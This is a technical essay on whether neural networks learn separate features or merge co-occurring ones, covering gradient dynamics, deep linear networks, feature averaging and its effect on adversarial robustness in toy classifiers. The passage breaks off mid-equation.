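# Do Neural Networks Learn Individual Features or Combinations of Features That Occur Together?

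## What does it mean to learn a feature rather than a combination?

A neural network computes an answer from an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, by passing numbers through several layers of simple units. The units between the input and the output are called hidden units. A hidden unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, then adds up the products and a constant called the bias. In the most common design, the ReLU, it outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. The incoming weights therefore determine which input pattern activates the unit. A layer's representation of an input is the pattern of activity that the input produces across the layer's hidden units. The last layer, the readout, turns the representation into the network's answer.

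Training usually starts with small random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. The training program measures the network's error on some examples, calculates which small change to each weight would reduce that error, makes those changes, and repeats. In supervised training, each example has a label, the correct answer, and the error is the mismatch between the network's answer and the label. Unsupervised training uses no labels; an autoencoder, for example, is trained to reproduce its input from its hidden representation. In their plain forms, both procedures only reduce an error, and that error includes no term for whether a hidden unit responds to one thing in the picture or to four.

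Here, a feature is a property of the input that can vary on its own, such as a stroke, a colour or an object part. In real data, features often co-occur, meaning that they appear in the same input more often than they would by chance. Dogs appear outdoors in photographs more often than cats do, and so, as *Quantifying Relevance in Learning and Inference* (2022) points out, the background is useful for telling dogs from cats. A network trained on co-occurring features can learn a detector for each feature or one detector for the pair, and the difference may not show until an input contains only one of them.

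### Wheels and windows

Suppose wheels and windows nearly always appear together in a set of street photographs, because the cars have both and the other scenes have neither. Let $a$ be 1 if a photograph contains wheels and 0 otherwise, and define $b$ the same way for windows. If we ignore noise, a hidden unit whose weights match wheels outputs $a$, and one whose weights match windows outputs $b$. A unit with weights halfway between the two patterns outputs $(a+b)/2$.

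| Photograph | Wheel unit | Window unit | Wheel-plus-window unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Empty street | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels alone | 1 | 0 | ½ |
| Windows alone | 0 | 1 | ½ |

If every training photograph belongs in the top two rows, the three units give identical outputs on all of them. Swapping one unit for another then leaves the training error unchanged, however many such photographs are added. A separate test set from the same streets would not reveal the difference either. The units do respond differently to a photograph of a bicycle, which has wheels but no windows. Whether the merged unit's half-strength response keeps it active depends on the bias. With a bias of −¼, the unit is active when either part appears alone, while with a bias of −¾, it is active only when both are present.

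If one photograph in a thousand shows a bicycle, the wheel unit and the merged unit differ in training error only because of that photograph. Whether so few exceptions are enough to distinguish the two is a question of identifiability, meaning whether the data and the stated assumptions determine the underlying features uniquely.

The difference matters in practice for transfer and distribution shift. In transfer, someone reuses a trained network's representation for a new task. A wheel unit from the street network would be a good start for recognising bicycles, while a wheel-plus-window unit would be a poor one. Distribution shift is a difference between training and test data. The relevant kind here is a change in which features occur together, such as when snow covers the windows of parked cars.

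*Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) reports a test similar to the bicycle test. Small networks with three hidden layers learned to classify images that contained both a symbol and a pattern, and were then tested on each cue alone. They scored about 97% on both cues together, 95% on the pattern alone and 33% on the symbol alone. The same kind of network could learn the symbols, reaching over 99% after training on symbols only. But networks trained only on patterns also scored about 33% to 34% on symbols, so training on both cues together had taught the networks nothing usable about the symbol. Increasing the number of hidden neurons from 10 to 500 made no difference.

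The network relied almost entirely on one cue. An even merger should have left the two cues about equally useful, so this does not look like one. The scores alone cannot show whether the hidden layers did not encode the symbol at all, or encoded it but the readout gave it no weight.

### Where merging can occur

A combination is easiest to see in a single unit's weights, as in the wheel-plus-window unit above. But a layer can keep features separate even if all its units respond to mixtures. Suppose a layer has two units with outputs $u_1 = 2a + b$ and $u_2 = a + 2b$. Both respond to wheels and to windows, but $(2u_1 - u_2)/3$ equals $a$ and $(2u_2 - u_1)/3$ equals $b$, so the next layer can recover either feature with one weighted sum. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) build a theory of network computation on codes of roughly this sort, in which each feature has its own pattern across several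 neurons and the patterns share neurons.

Merging in the layer as a whole is a stronger condition. If both units output $a + b$, wheels and windows move the layer's activity along the same direction (a weighted combination of its units), so no reweighting of the units can recover the wheels alone. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced this outcome in small networks that had to represent several features in a few hidden dimensions. When two correlated features had to share room for one, the network kept their normalised sum, $(a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and dropped their difference, $(a-b)/\sqrt{2}$. In the car example, the sum roughly measures how much car is present, but telling a wheel from a window requires the difference.

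The same networks gave correlated features separate, perpendicular directions when there was room, which counts against any claim that co-occurrence always leads to merging. But the setting favoured separation. The paired features switched on and off together, but their strengths varied independently, so the training data contained a reason to keep them apart that is missing from the table above.

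The last place the merger can happen is the readout. Suppose one network has a clean wheel unit and a clean window unit, and its readout answers "car" when $a + b - 1.5$ is positive. Another has only the merged unit and answers "car" when $(a+b)/2 - 0.75$ is positive. The second expression is half the first, so the two networks give the same answer to every photograph, including bicycles and snowed-in cars. Both miss the car with covered windows. The bicycle test can therefore show that a network treats the pair as a unit, but not where the merger happens. Finding where requires looking inside the network, for instance with a linear probe, a simple linear classifier trained on the frozen representation to test whether a feature can be read from it. The location also determines the repair, since retraining the readout is enough to fix the network with clean units, while the network with the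 merged unit needs a change to the hidden layer itself.

These levels can differ within one network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into object categories. They found a neuron that detects cars by combining window features at the top of its field of view with wheel features at the bottom. The combination is useful, but wheels and windows remain available as separate features in the layers below. A combined detector is evidence of merging only if the separate features are missing at that stage and the task, or some later task, needs them.

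In the next layer of InceptionV1, the car feature is spread over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, which is different from the merging discussed here but easily confused with it. Superposition stores unrelated features in the same neurons. It works because cars and dogs seldom appear in the same place, so a later layer can distinguish which feature is active. Wheels and windows are the opposite case because they are almost always active together. A neuron can also combine related and unrelated features, as does one in the same network that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. The first two plausibly belong together because cats have both, but the car fronts have no visible connection to either.

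### Two causes

One reason a network might merge features is that they occur together in the same input. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) describes a category as a set of features that each occur with high probability in some group of items and with lower probability elsewhere, and shows a network extracting three such categories from background noise. Learning which features go together is a large part of what networks are for, but it becomes a problem when a network learns the group instead of the individual features.

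The other cause needs no co-occurrence at all. Suppose that someone crops the street photographs so that each crop shows either a wheel or a window, never both, and labels every crop "car", against crops of leaves and paving with the label "not car". Wheels and windows now never meet in one input, but they share a label. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Feature Averaging*, analyse an idealised version. Their data contain $k$ features, represented by mutually perpendicular vectors $\mu_1, \dots, \mu_k$ of equal length. Each input is one of these vectors plus random noise,

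$$x = \mu_j + \xi,$$

and its label, +1 or −1, depends only on which of two groups $j$ belongs to. For a network with one trained layer of ReLU units and small initial weights, they prove that gradient descent brings each hidden unit's weights close to an average of the features in one group. This is feature averaging.

Discussions of merging often treat the two causes as one because both can leave a unit with weights halfway between a wheel and a window. You can't tell from the weights alone which cause was at work, but the data differ. When features co-occur, the examples that would separate them are rare or absent. In the cropped set, every example shows one feature without the other, but the network still merges them because the label is the same for both.

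Finer labels address the second problem. Li and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a network trained to name the individual feature learns the features individually. But finer labels don't help when features always co-occur. If every photograph with wheels also has windows, the labels "contains wheels" and "contains windows" are identical across the dataset. Someone then has to add a picture of something with wheels but no windows, such as a bicycle, or mark where each part lies in the picture.

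### What counts as a feature

So far, "feature" has meant something in the picture, but much of the literature uses the word for something in the network. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate the two with terms from the philosophy of mind. The content is the property that a representation stands for, such as a curve, and the vehicle is the neuron or direction that carries it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists individual neurons, linear directions and circuit components among the things that researchers call features, and attributes the variety to real disagreement about the right level of analysis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines a feature as a geometric structure in a network's activity that corresponds to a human concept, and adds the causal condition that strengthening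 or suppressing the structure should change the behaviour associated with that concept.

The answer to the title question depends on how we define a feature. If any direction in a layer's activity counts, then the direction for $(a+b)/2$ is a feature, and a network that has merged wheels and windows has still "learned a feature", which makes the question empty. Elhage and colleagues saw this problem and decided against defining features as arbitrary functions of the input, because "cat" and "car" seem to be features in a way that "cat plus car" does not. Their preferred working definition is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they concede is slightly circular. This definition also depends on the training data. If wheels and windows always appear together in the training photographs, giving each its own neuron does not reduce error, however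 large the network is. The pair might therefore count as one feature in those photographs and as two in a collection that includes bicycles.

Learning theorists use another definition, which *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) explains: a network learns features if its neural tangent kernel changes during training. The kernel measures how much a small weight change that affects the output for one input also affects the output for another. This definition is precise, but it concerns whether the network's internal measure of similarity has changed, not whether the network has learned wheels and windows separately. In *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, Göring, London and colleagues (2025) found that a kernel-based measure of the amount of feature learning could not distinguish an image classifier trained on correct labels from one trained on shuffled labels.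 A theorem that a network is in the "feature learning" regime is therefore not evidence that it learns features separately.

A feature's content and its direction can settle at different times in training. In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026) followed about fifty persistent features in each of two small language models through training. What these features responded to was largely fixed within the first 1% of training, but their directions were close to random at that point and took most of the remaining training to settle. The features were therefore learned much earlier if they are defined by content than if they are defined by direction.

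A harder problem is that whether something counts as a feature or a combination may depend on how finely one divides it. A wheel, for example, can be described as one thing or as a tyre and a rim. Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true decomposition into parts, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) notes that existing methods do not yield a unique one. Defining a feature as a property that can vary on its own does not remove the problem but makes it manageable, because one can check whether tyres vary separately from rims in any given collection of inputs. The answer is then relative to a stated range of inputs, which seems to be as much as one can get.

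### The claims at stake

One claim is that training merges features. In a strong version of this claim, Li and colleagues argue that gradient descent leads supervised networks to rely on an average of the useful features when they could have used each one. The argument for unsupervised training is different. *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* explores a suggestion by Demian Till about sparse autoencoders, which represent another network's activity with as few active units as possible. Because training penalizes activity, using one unit for a common pair of features can incur a smaller penalty than using two units that fire together. The wheel and window features in InceptionV1 are a reason to doubt that merging is universal, so a useful version of the claim needs to specify under what conditions merging happens and at which of the three places.

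The other claim is that separate detection would make networks more robust and their representations easier to transfer. Li and colleagues prove a version of the robustness claim, showing that in their setting the averaged solution tolerates much smaller changes to the input than a network with one detector per feature. The bicycle argument makes the transfer claim plausible, but it is not a measurement. Both claims also assume that the network lacks separate detectors. If a trained network already has clean wheel and window units, but its readout outputs "car" only when both are active, it will still miss the car under the snow, and more separation in the hidden layer would not help.

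## Why does training merge features that occur together?

The simplest network that merges co-occurring features is a linear regression, which has no hidden layer. Its two inputs, A and B, might measure how much wheel and how much window a photograph contains. Each has mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The target is A alone, so the correct weights are 1 on A and 0 on B. Gradient descent eventually finds these weights, but first it puts a good deal of weight on B.

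At the first training step, both weights are zero, so the error is A itself. Raising the weight on B reduces that error because B predicts A fairly well. The first update to B's weight is 0.8 times as large as the update to A's. Training starts lowering B's weight only once the two weights together account for most of what A and B have in common.

With very small steps, gradient descent becomes gradient flow,

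$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\Sigma\,(w - w^*), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $w$ holds the current weights, $w^*$ the correct ones, and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ records how the inputs vary and how they vary together. Along each eigenvector of $\Sigma$ the weights move independently of the other eigenvectors, and the remaining error in the weights shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the eigenvalue. Here the eigenvectors are the sum, $A + B$, with eigenvalue 1.8, and the difference, $A - B$, with eigenvalue 0.2. The network therefore learns the sum nine times as fast as the difference. Starting from zero, the weights are

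$$w_A = 1 - \tfrac12\left(e^{-1.8t} + e^{-0.2t}\right), \qquad w_B = \tfrac12\left(e^{-0.2t} - e^{-1.8t}\right).$$

| Time | Weight on A | Weight on B | Mean squared error, correlation 0.8 | Mean squared error, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.092 | 0.349 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.046 | 0.225 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.014 | 0.068 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.002 | 0.009 |

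By time 2 the error on the training distribution has fallen by 95%, but B still has about half as much weight as A. If A and B become uncorrelated, the same weights give about five times the error. The ratio stays near five from then on because almost all the remaining error lies along the difference between A and B, which has a variance of 0.4 in the training data and 2 when A and B are uncorrelated.

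So merging in this example is a stage of training, and its length depends on the correlation $\rho$, since the eigenvalues are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.99, the network learns the sum 199 times as fast as the difference. At a correlation of 1, the second eigenvalue is zero, so the network never learns the difference and the weights stop at ½ and ½, which is the wheel-plus-window unit from the street photographs.

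### When the merger lasts

Stopping training early is the most obvious way to make the merger permanent. People often stop when the error on held-out examples levels off, but these examples, like the test set from the same streets, distinguish the features no more clearly than the training examples do.

A penalty on large weights, a common form of regularisation, has a similar effect, and more training doesn't remove it. If we add 0.2 times the sum of the squared weights to the mean squared error, the network recovers a fraction $\lambda/(\lambda + 0.2)$ of the correct weight along each eigenvector. This is 90% for the sum and 50% for the difference, so the final weights are 0.7 on A and 0.2 on B.

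Noise in the labels can still be a reason to keep the penalty. With a limited number of noisy examples, the variance of an estimated weight is inversely proportional to the eigenvalue, so the estimate for the difference has nine times the variance of the estimate for the sum. If there are few examples, a network that learns the difference fully may mostly be fitting noise. Leaving it half-learned can give better predictions, at least while A and B stay correlated.

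Width matters when the network has more than one output. Suppose it must output both A and B through a single linear hidden unit. As in the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, the error is lowest when the unit carries the sum, and both outputs become $(A+B)/2$. Each output then has a mean squared error of 0.1, which further training will not reduce. The features merge even though the labels distinguish A from B.

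### Deep linear networks

Adding a hidden layer changes how a network learns, even if the layer is linear. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied networks that compute $y = W_2 W_1 x$, with no ReLU or other nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only what a single layer of weights could. But the gradient for each layer is multiplied by the weights of the other, so when both layers' weights start small, learning is slow at first and then speeds up.

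Their analysis breaks the correlations between inputs and outputs into modes by a singular value decomposition,

$$\Sigma^{yx} = \sum_\alpha s_\alpha\, u_\alpha v_\alpha^{T}.$$

Each mode pairs one pattern across the inputs, $v_\alpha$, with one pattern across the outputs, $u_\alpha$, and has a strength $s_\alpha$. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and the initial weights are small and suitably aligned, each mode grows independently. Its strength in the network, $q$, follows

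$$\tau \frac{dq}{dt} = 2q\,(s - q),$$

where $\tau$ sets the time scale. This gives an S-shaped curve, a long flat start and then a quick rise to $s$, and the time to learn the mode is roughly proportional to $1/s$. What the network acquires at each rise is a whole mode, which will usually be a combination of several input features.

The assumption of uncorrelated inputs rules out A and B, which merged because they are correlated. *On The Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) uses a version of the solution that allows correlated inputs, provided that the input correlations and the input-output correlations share the same input patterns. The condition holds for A and B if the network has two linear hidden units and must output both. Suppose each mode starts at a strength of 0.001 and $\tau$ is 1. The sum reaches half its final strength at time 1.9 and the difference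 at time 17.3. At time 5, the network's output for A has a weight of 0.504 on A and 0.496 on B, whereas the regression without a hidden layer had reached 0.82 and 0.18 by then. The merger in the regression was partial and began to fade at once, but the network with a hidden layer spends a long plateau with A and B almost perfectly merged.

Training can also temporarily merge items in the same category. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* works through an example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. The network receives an item and must output its properties, such as whether it can move or fly. After a mode common to all four items, the strongest mode distinguishes animals from plants, and weaker ones distinguish the bird from the fish and the flower from the tree. When the network has learned only the first two modes, the canary and the salmon produce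 the same hidden representation. Its best output for "can fly" is then one half for both, although only the canary can fly. The paper connects such errors to the false beliefs that children hold for long stretches of development.

More training corrects the error about the salmon if the hidden layer has enough units. With only two hidden units the error remains, because a narrow linear layer ends up with only the strongest modes it can hold. Saxe and colleagues note that solutions built from weaker modes exist but are unstable. The cause differs slightly from that in the A and B example. The canary and the salmon never appear in the same input, and the network groups them because they share some properties, which is closer to merging through a shared label.

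Jarvis and colleagues also describe a merger that lasts even in a wide network trained to the end. A small version of their data has eight objects, each with three two-valued features (size, shape and colour) and a unique index. Part of the required output depends only on the three features, so a network could produce that part without the index and would then also handle objects it had never seen. But the features and index always occur together, and a linear network trained from small weights produces 8/9 of this output from the features and 1/9 from the index, if the index has the same scale as a single feature. This split fits every training example, so further training doesn't correct it.

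Jarvis and colleagues prove that, for every dataset in their family, ordinary dense networks fail to learn the features-only solution. Networks with separate modules learn it only if the modules split the features from the index exactly. The same tendencies appeared in a convolutional network that labelled handwritten numbers from 0 to 999. This comes close to a general proof that training produces combinations where separate features would be enough. But the size of the effect varies a great deal. With ten features and all 1,024 objects in training, the same arithmetic gives the index a share of 1/1,025, which would hardly matter.

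### What carries over to nonlinear networks

The modes of a linear network have no exact counterpart in real networks, which are nonlinear. In one simulation, Saxe and colleagues compared their formula with a network of tanh units, which squash large values. They used 32 uncorrelated input patterns, each linked to 1,000 output features generated from a branching tree. The tanh network learned the modes in much the same way as the linear one, though they warned that this similarity probably depends on the problem.

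The best evidence that a merged stage also occurs with ReLU units comes from a very small network. In *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) study a "student" network that learns to reproduce the output of a fixed "teacher" network. Each network adds the outputs of two ReLU units. The teacher's two weight vectors have equal length and are at most 90 degrees apart, and the student starts from very small weights. Both student units first turn towards the direction halfway between the two teacher units. Then they split, and from typical starting weights each ends up matching one teacher unit.

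The halfway point is a saddle, meaning the gradient is zero there but the error still falls along at least one direction, so training can leave it. The proof also shows that training can't get permanently stuck anywhere else, as long as neither student unit has zero weights. For one kind of initialisation, the time needed to escape the saddle grows only with the logarithm of the number of inputs.

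The inputs in this case are uncorrelated. While the student's weights are small, each unit moves as if the other were absent, toward the average direction, which best fits the teacher for a single unit. Once the units have grown enough to account for the average between them, the remaining error drives them apart. A merged stage can therefore arise without co-occurrence, whenever two features contribute to the same output and their average is easier to detect than their difference. The theory assumes unlimited data and a student the same size as its teacher, so it can't be used to predict how often larger networks stop training on the plateau. According to the survey *Compressive Sensing* (2026), units in two-layer ReLU networks with small initial weights often align with a few directions early in training, but extending the theory to more layers is still largely an open problem.

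In other tasks, shared units are part of the final solution. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) trained ReLU networks to output an object's properties, given the object and one of three contexts. Some properties were the same in every context, while others applied in only one. The trained networks behaved as if their hidden units formed four overlapping groups, rather than the tidier arrangement of a separate group for each context. The context-dependent groups were each active in two of the three contexts, and each produced some wrong outputs, which the others cancelled.

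According to Jarvis and colleagues, training merges features because reusing units across contexts reduces the error fastest. Adding contexts or hidden layers made the reuse stronger. The layer as a whole loses nothing, because the final outputs are correct. But their correctness depends on a balance between the groups, so upsetting that balance would produce errors.

Training doesn't always merge features when it could. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera et al., 2026) trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 units on data from 25 well-separated clusters. Each cluster had its own two input coordinates, one marking the cluster and the other determining the answer. Although the networks received no cluster labels, many units specialised in a single cluster: their weights pointed almost entirely along that cluster's two coordinates. In networks with ReLU units, about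 16% of the units that contributed noticeably to the output specialised this way, compared with about 78% in networks with GELU units, a smoother variant. After the weights were shuffled at random, essentially none met the same threshold for specialisation.

Ordinary training produced this separation between clusters. Within a cluster, though, a specialised unit could still combine the marker with the predictive coordinate. This is useful because the predictive coordinate only matters in that cluster, and a unit that didn't depend on the marker would respond to irrelevant variation in other clusters. The two coordinates also vary independently within the cluster, so the experiment doesn't test whether a network can separate strongly correlated features. It is evidence against the idea that small networks learn one general-purpose mixture regardless of the data.

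### The case for merging

When the inputs are noisy, merging A and B is the right choice as long as they stay correlated, whereas so far the weight on B has been a defect that training should eventually remove. Suppose the network receives A and B with independent noise of variance 0.2 added to each, while the target is still the clean value of A. The best weights are now 0.7 on A and 0.2 on B, the same as with the penalty on large weights. They give an error of 0.140, compared with 0.167 for the best network that ignores B. If A and B then become uncorrelated, the error of the merged network rises to 0.236, while the error of the network that ignores B stays at 0.167.

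Merging features helps more when many inputs are noisy readings of one cause. Suppose each reading is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent. A majority vote over three readings is right about 90% of the time, and over nine readings about 98%. A network that kept a separate detector for each reading would still have to combine their outputs somewhere to get this benefit.

Cornacchia and Massoulié (2026), in *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features*, turn this intuition into a theorem. In their model there are $N$ hidden causes $s_1, \dots, s_N$, each independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The $d$ observed inputs fall into $N$ clusters, and each input in cluster $i$ is a noisy copy of that cluster's cause,

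$$x_j = s_i\,\xi_j,$$

where the random factors $\xi_j$ are independent of one another and of the causes. The label can be any function of the causes. The number of causes stays fixed while the number of inputs grows.

The hidden causes can be detected in the data if every cluster holds at least a fixed share of the total signal and the total signal grows in proportion to the number of inputs. Cornacchia and Massoulié call this identifiability, but it refers to identifying the hidden causes. Nothing in the model requires the network to distinguish between inputs in the same cluster.

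Under these conditions, the number of examples needed for a given accuracy grows only as a power of the logarithm of $d$. Replacing a hundred measurements of the same few causes with ten thousand would therefore require only slightly more examples. In earlier results that the paper cites for unstructured inputs, the number grows as a power of $d$ itself, with an exponent that depends on the target function.

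The proof uses a simplified form of training in which the first layer takes a single gradient step and is then frozen while the readout is trained. The main theorem also needs a special polynomial activation function and a number of hidden units that grows like $2^N$. A second theorem covers ReLU units with a much weaker signal, but only for equal-sized clusters of two-valued inputs and for labels that satisfy an extra condition.

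After the single gradient step, each hidden unit has pooled the inputs within every cluster and mixed the causes together, so it responds to a weighted sum such as $s_1 + 0.5\,s_2$. This mixing need not lose information. The sum takes the values 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5 for the four combinations of causes, and units with different biases let the readout distinguish them. If the weights were equal, $s_1 + s_2$ would be zero for two different combinations, and the readout could not compute a label that depended on $s_1$ alone. The proof relies on random initial weights to make such ties unlikely.

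Cornacchia and Massoulié then tested whether the result holds in ordinary training, where both layers learn together. The label was the product of three hidden causes, which is hard to learn because no single cause or pair of causes helps predict it. They trained ReLU networks with 1,000 hidden units, flipping each input with probability 0.2. Beyond a certain number of inputs, the number of examples needed stayed roughly constant as they added more inputs. The networks needed more and more examples as the flip probability rose towards one half, where an input carries no information.

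They also used measurements of gene activity in about 12,000 blood cells. Genes that belong to the same biological programme tend to be active together, and the correlations showed a block structure. A network with 128 hidden units learned to sort the cells into three types. For a given number of training cells, its accuracy barely changed as the number of genes increased beyond 200. This fits the theory, though the three types were already well separated in the data. The accuracy curves also don't show whether the hidden units pooled the genes in each block or relied on a few informative genes.

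This argument justifies merging wheels and windows only if both are just noisy readings of "car". The model assumes that an input has no meaning beyond its cause, but a window does, because someone may later need to know about windows in particular. The training data alone can't show which description is right, since two inputs with a correlation of 0.8 could be noisy readings of one thing or different things that often appear together.

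*An empirical study of task and feature correlations* (2025) considers a network that Alice trains for her task and Bob reuses for his. In a small example, her network learns a weight on an input that only Bob needs, because that input correlates with one she needs. Merging the two features this way helps Bob unless they are negatively correlated, in which case his accuracy falls below random guessing because the network has learned the input he needs with the wrong sign.

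## Do features that share a label get merged, and does this make networks easier to fool?

The cropped street photographs showed that a shared label can merge wheels and windows even if they never appear together. In Li and colleagues' idealised data, inputs that share a feature form a cluster centred on the feature vector $\mu_j$. Each input has $d$ coordinates, and the $k$ centres are perpendicular, each with length $\sqrt d$. The noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, so it is about as long as a centre. Similar numbers of clusters are labelled +1 and −1.

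The network has one hidden layer of $2m$ ReLU units. Half of them, the positive units, have a readout weight of $1/m$, and the other half have $-1/m$. Training adjusts the units' incoming weights and biases but leaves the readout weights fixed. The sign of the output is the predicted label.

### Why the weights become averages

Each step of gradient descent changes a positive unit's weights using only the training inputs that currently activate it. The step adds a small multiple of each such input labelled +1 and subtracts a small multiple of each one labelled −1. Because the inputs in a cluster share a centre, the weights build up into a weighted sum of the centres, plus noise. Let $\lambda_j$ be the unit's response to the centre of cluster $j$, leaving out its small initial value. For a cluster labelled +1, one step raises it by

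$$\Delta\lambda_j = \frac{\eta\, d}{n\, m}\sum_i g_i .$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $n$ is the number of training examples, and the sum covers the inputs in cluster $j$ that activate the unit. The factor $g_i$ is ½ when the network's output favours neither label for input $i$, and falls towards 0 as its confidence in the correct label grows.

This increase could differ between clusters if they had different numbers of examples, but each has about $n/k$. It could also differ if the unit responded to more of the inputs in one cluster than in another, but with small initial weights that difference disappears almost at once. The synthetic experiment of Li and colleagues used $k = 10$, $d = 3072$, $n = 1000$, $m = 5$, a learning rate of 0.001 and random initial weights with a standard deviation of 0.00001. At the start, a unit is active on roughly half the inputs in each cluster, so the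 first step raises $\lambda_j$ by about 0.015 for every cluster in the unit's class. The initial weights contribute only about 0.0008 to the unit's response, so after one step the unit responds to essentially every input in its class, regardless of which ones it responded to at the start.

The factors $g_i$ then keep the clusters balanced. If one cluster gets ahead, the network becomes more confident about that cluster's inputs, so their $g_i$ fall and the other clusters catch up. Meanwhile, inputs from the other class push the unit's weights away until those inputs no longer activate the unit.

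The theorem describes the result after a finite number of training steps. With high probability, the weights of every positive unit are close to

$$w = \frac{\lambda}{d}\sum_{j \,\in\, \text{class } +1}\mu_j ,$$

with the corresponding sum over the other class for the negative units. The biases are small, and the network classifies almost every new input correctly. The proof requires $d$ to be at least of order $k^{10}$, $n$ to be at least of order $k^7$, the number of units to be proportional to $k$, and the learning rate and initial weights to be very small. For ten clusters, those powers are ten billion dimensions and ten million examples. Li and colleagues say that these conditions may not be the tightest possible, and in their experiment averaging appeared with only 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples.

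They measured the averaging with cosines, which are 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. An exact average of five perpendicular centres has a cosine of $1/\sqrt5$, or about 0.45, with each of them. In the experiment, each unit had nearly equal cosines with the five centres in its own class and smaller ones with the other five. Increasing the training set to 50,000 examples didn't prevent the averaging. They concluded from further runs that a small learning rate and small initial weights are both necessary. That fits the arithmetic above, since at the largest initial scale they tried, 0.001, the initial response would be about 0.08, five times the size of the first push.

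All the positive units end up with nearly the same weights, so the merger affects the whole layer. Apart from noise, the five centres in a class produce almost the same representation, and reweighting the units can't separate them. In a related result, *Neural Collapse Under Gradient Flow on Shallow ReLU Networks* (Min et al., 2025) proves that a two-layer ReLU network trained on a certain kind of well-separated data shows neural collapse, in which the representations of all examples in a class converge to one point.

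### How far an input has to move

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make the network give a wrong answer. The robust radius is the largest change, measured as a distance, that leaves the answer correct. Both are easy to calculate for an exact averaging network if there is no noise.

Take ten clusters, five in each class, and an input at the centre $\mu_1$, which has the label +1. The averaging network compares two scores,

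$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{+}\mu_j\cdot x\Big) - \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{-}\mu_j\cdot x\Big),$$

where the sums cover the +1 and −1 clusters. At $\mu_1$ the scores are $d$ and 0. The attack subtracts a little of every feature in the correct class and adds a little of every feature in the other class:

$$x' = \mu_1 - \varepsilon\Big(\sum_{+}\mu_j - \sum_{-}\mu_j\Big).$$

The five subtractions together lower the first score to $(1-5\varepsilon)d$, and the five additions together raise the second to $5\varepsilon d$. The scores are equal when $\varepsilon$ is one tenth. The input has then moved a distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt{kd} = \sqrt{d/k}$, or about 17.5 when $d$ is 3,072. No feature has changed by more than a tenth of its normal strength, but the averaging unit adds the small changes together.

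Two centres are $\sqrt{2d}$ apart, so the halfway point between them is about 39 from each. A network with one detector per feature can come close to this limit if each detector ignores weak responses. Li and colleagues build such a network by giving each unit the weights $\mu_j$ and a bias of $-d/2$. The table shows what happens to $\mu_1$ when the same attack moves it by 17.5. Scores are in multiples of $d$.

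| Network | Score for the correct class | Score for the wrong class | Shortest move to a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging units | 0.5 | 0.5 | 17.5 |
| Separate units, no bias | 0.9 | 0.5 | 22.6 |
| Separate units, bias $-d/2$ | 0.4 | 0 | 39.2 |

The middle row shows that separate features don't account for all the robustness. Without a bias, five units for the wrong class can each respond weakly, and the readout adds up their responses much as the averaging unit did. The distance to a wrong answer then shrinks as the number of clusters grows, at the same rate as for the averaging network. The bias prevents this by silencing weak responses, but a move of 27.7 directly away from $\mu_1$ also silences the correct unit, so the network gives no answer.

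A perturbation of length 17.5 can change the answer even though the noise in the theorem has a length of about 55, because the noise is spread over 3,072 perpendicular directions and its component along the direction of the attack is usually only about 1. A network can therefore have nearly perfect accuracy on noisy test inputs and still fail on much smaller changes in the direction of an attack.

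The theorem establishes only how the two radii grow. For balanced classes, the proof guarantees that the averaging network can be fooled by a change of length $4\sqrt{d/k}$, and that the network trained on finer labels withstands any change shorter than $\sqrt d/10$. With ten clusters and 3,072 dimensions, these lengths are about 70 and 5.5, so the guarantees don't show that either network is more robust. They show that the network trained on finer labels is more robust only when there are more than 1,600 clusters. The noise-free calculation is better evidence for small numbers of clusters, but it assumes exact averages.

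### What finer labels change

Li and colleagues also train a network on examples labelled with their cluster instead of their class. The network has one output per cluster and a separate group of units for each output. Training on an input from cluster 1 moves the weights of the units for output 1 towards $\mu_1$ and those of every other active group away from it, including the groups for clusters in the same class. Under the same assumptions as before, each unit's weights converge to a multiple of a single centre. The network then predicts the class by adding up the probabilities of the clusters in each class, and its robust radius is of order $\sqrt d$, the best possible up to a constant.

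The cluster labels don't force this result. In a counterexample, the unit for cluster $j$ has the weights

$$w_j = \mu_j + \sum_{l \,\in\, \text{class of } j}\mu_l ,$$

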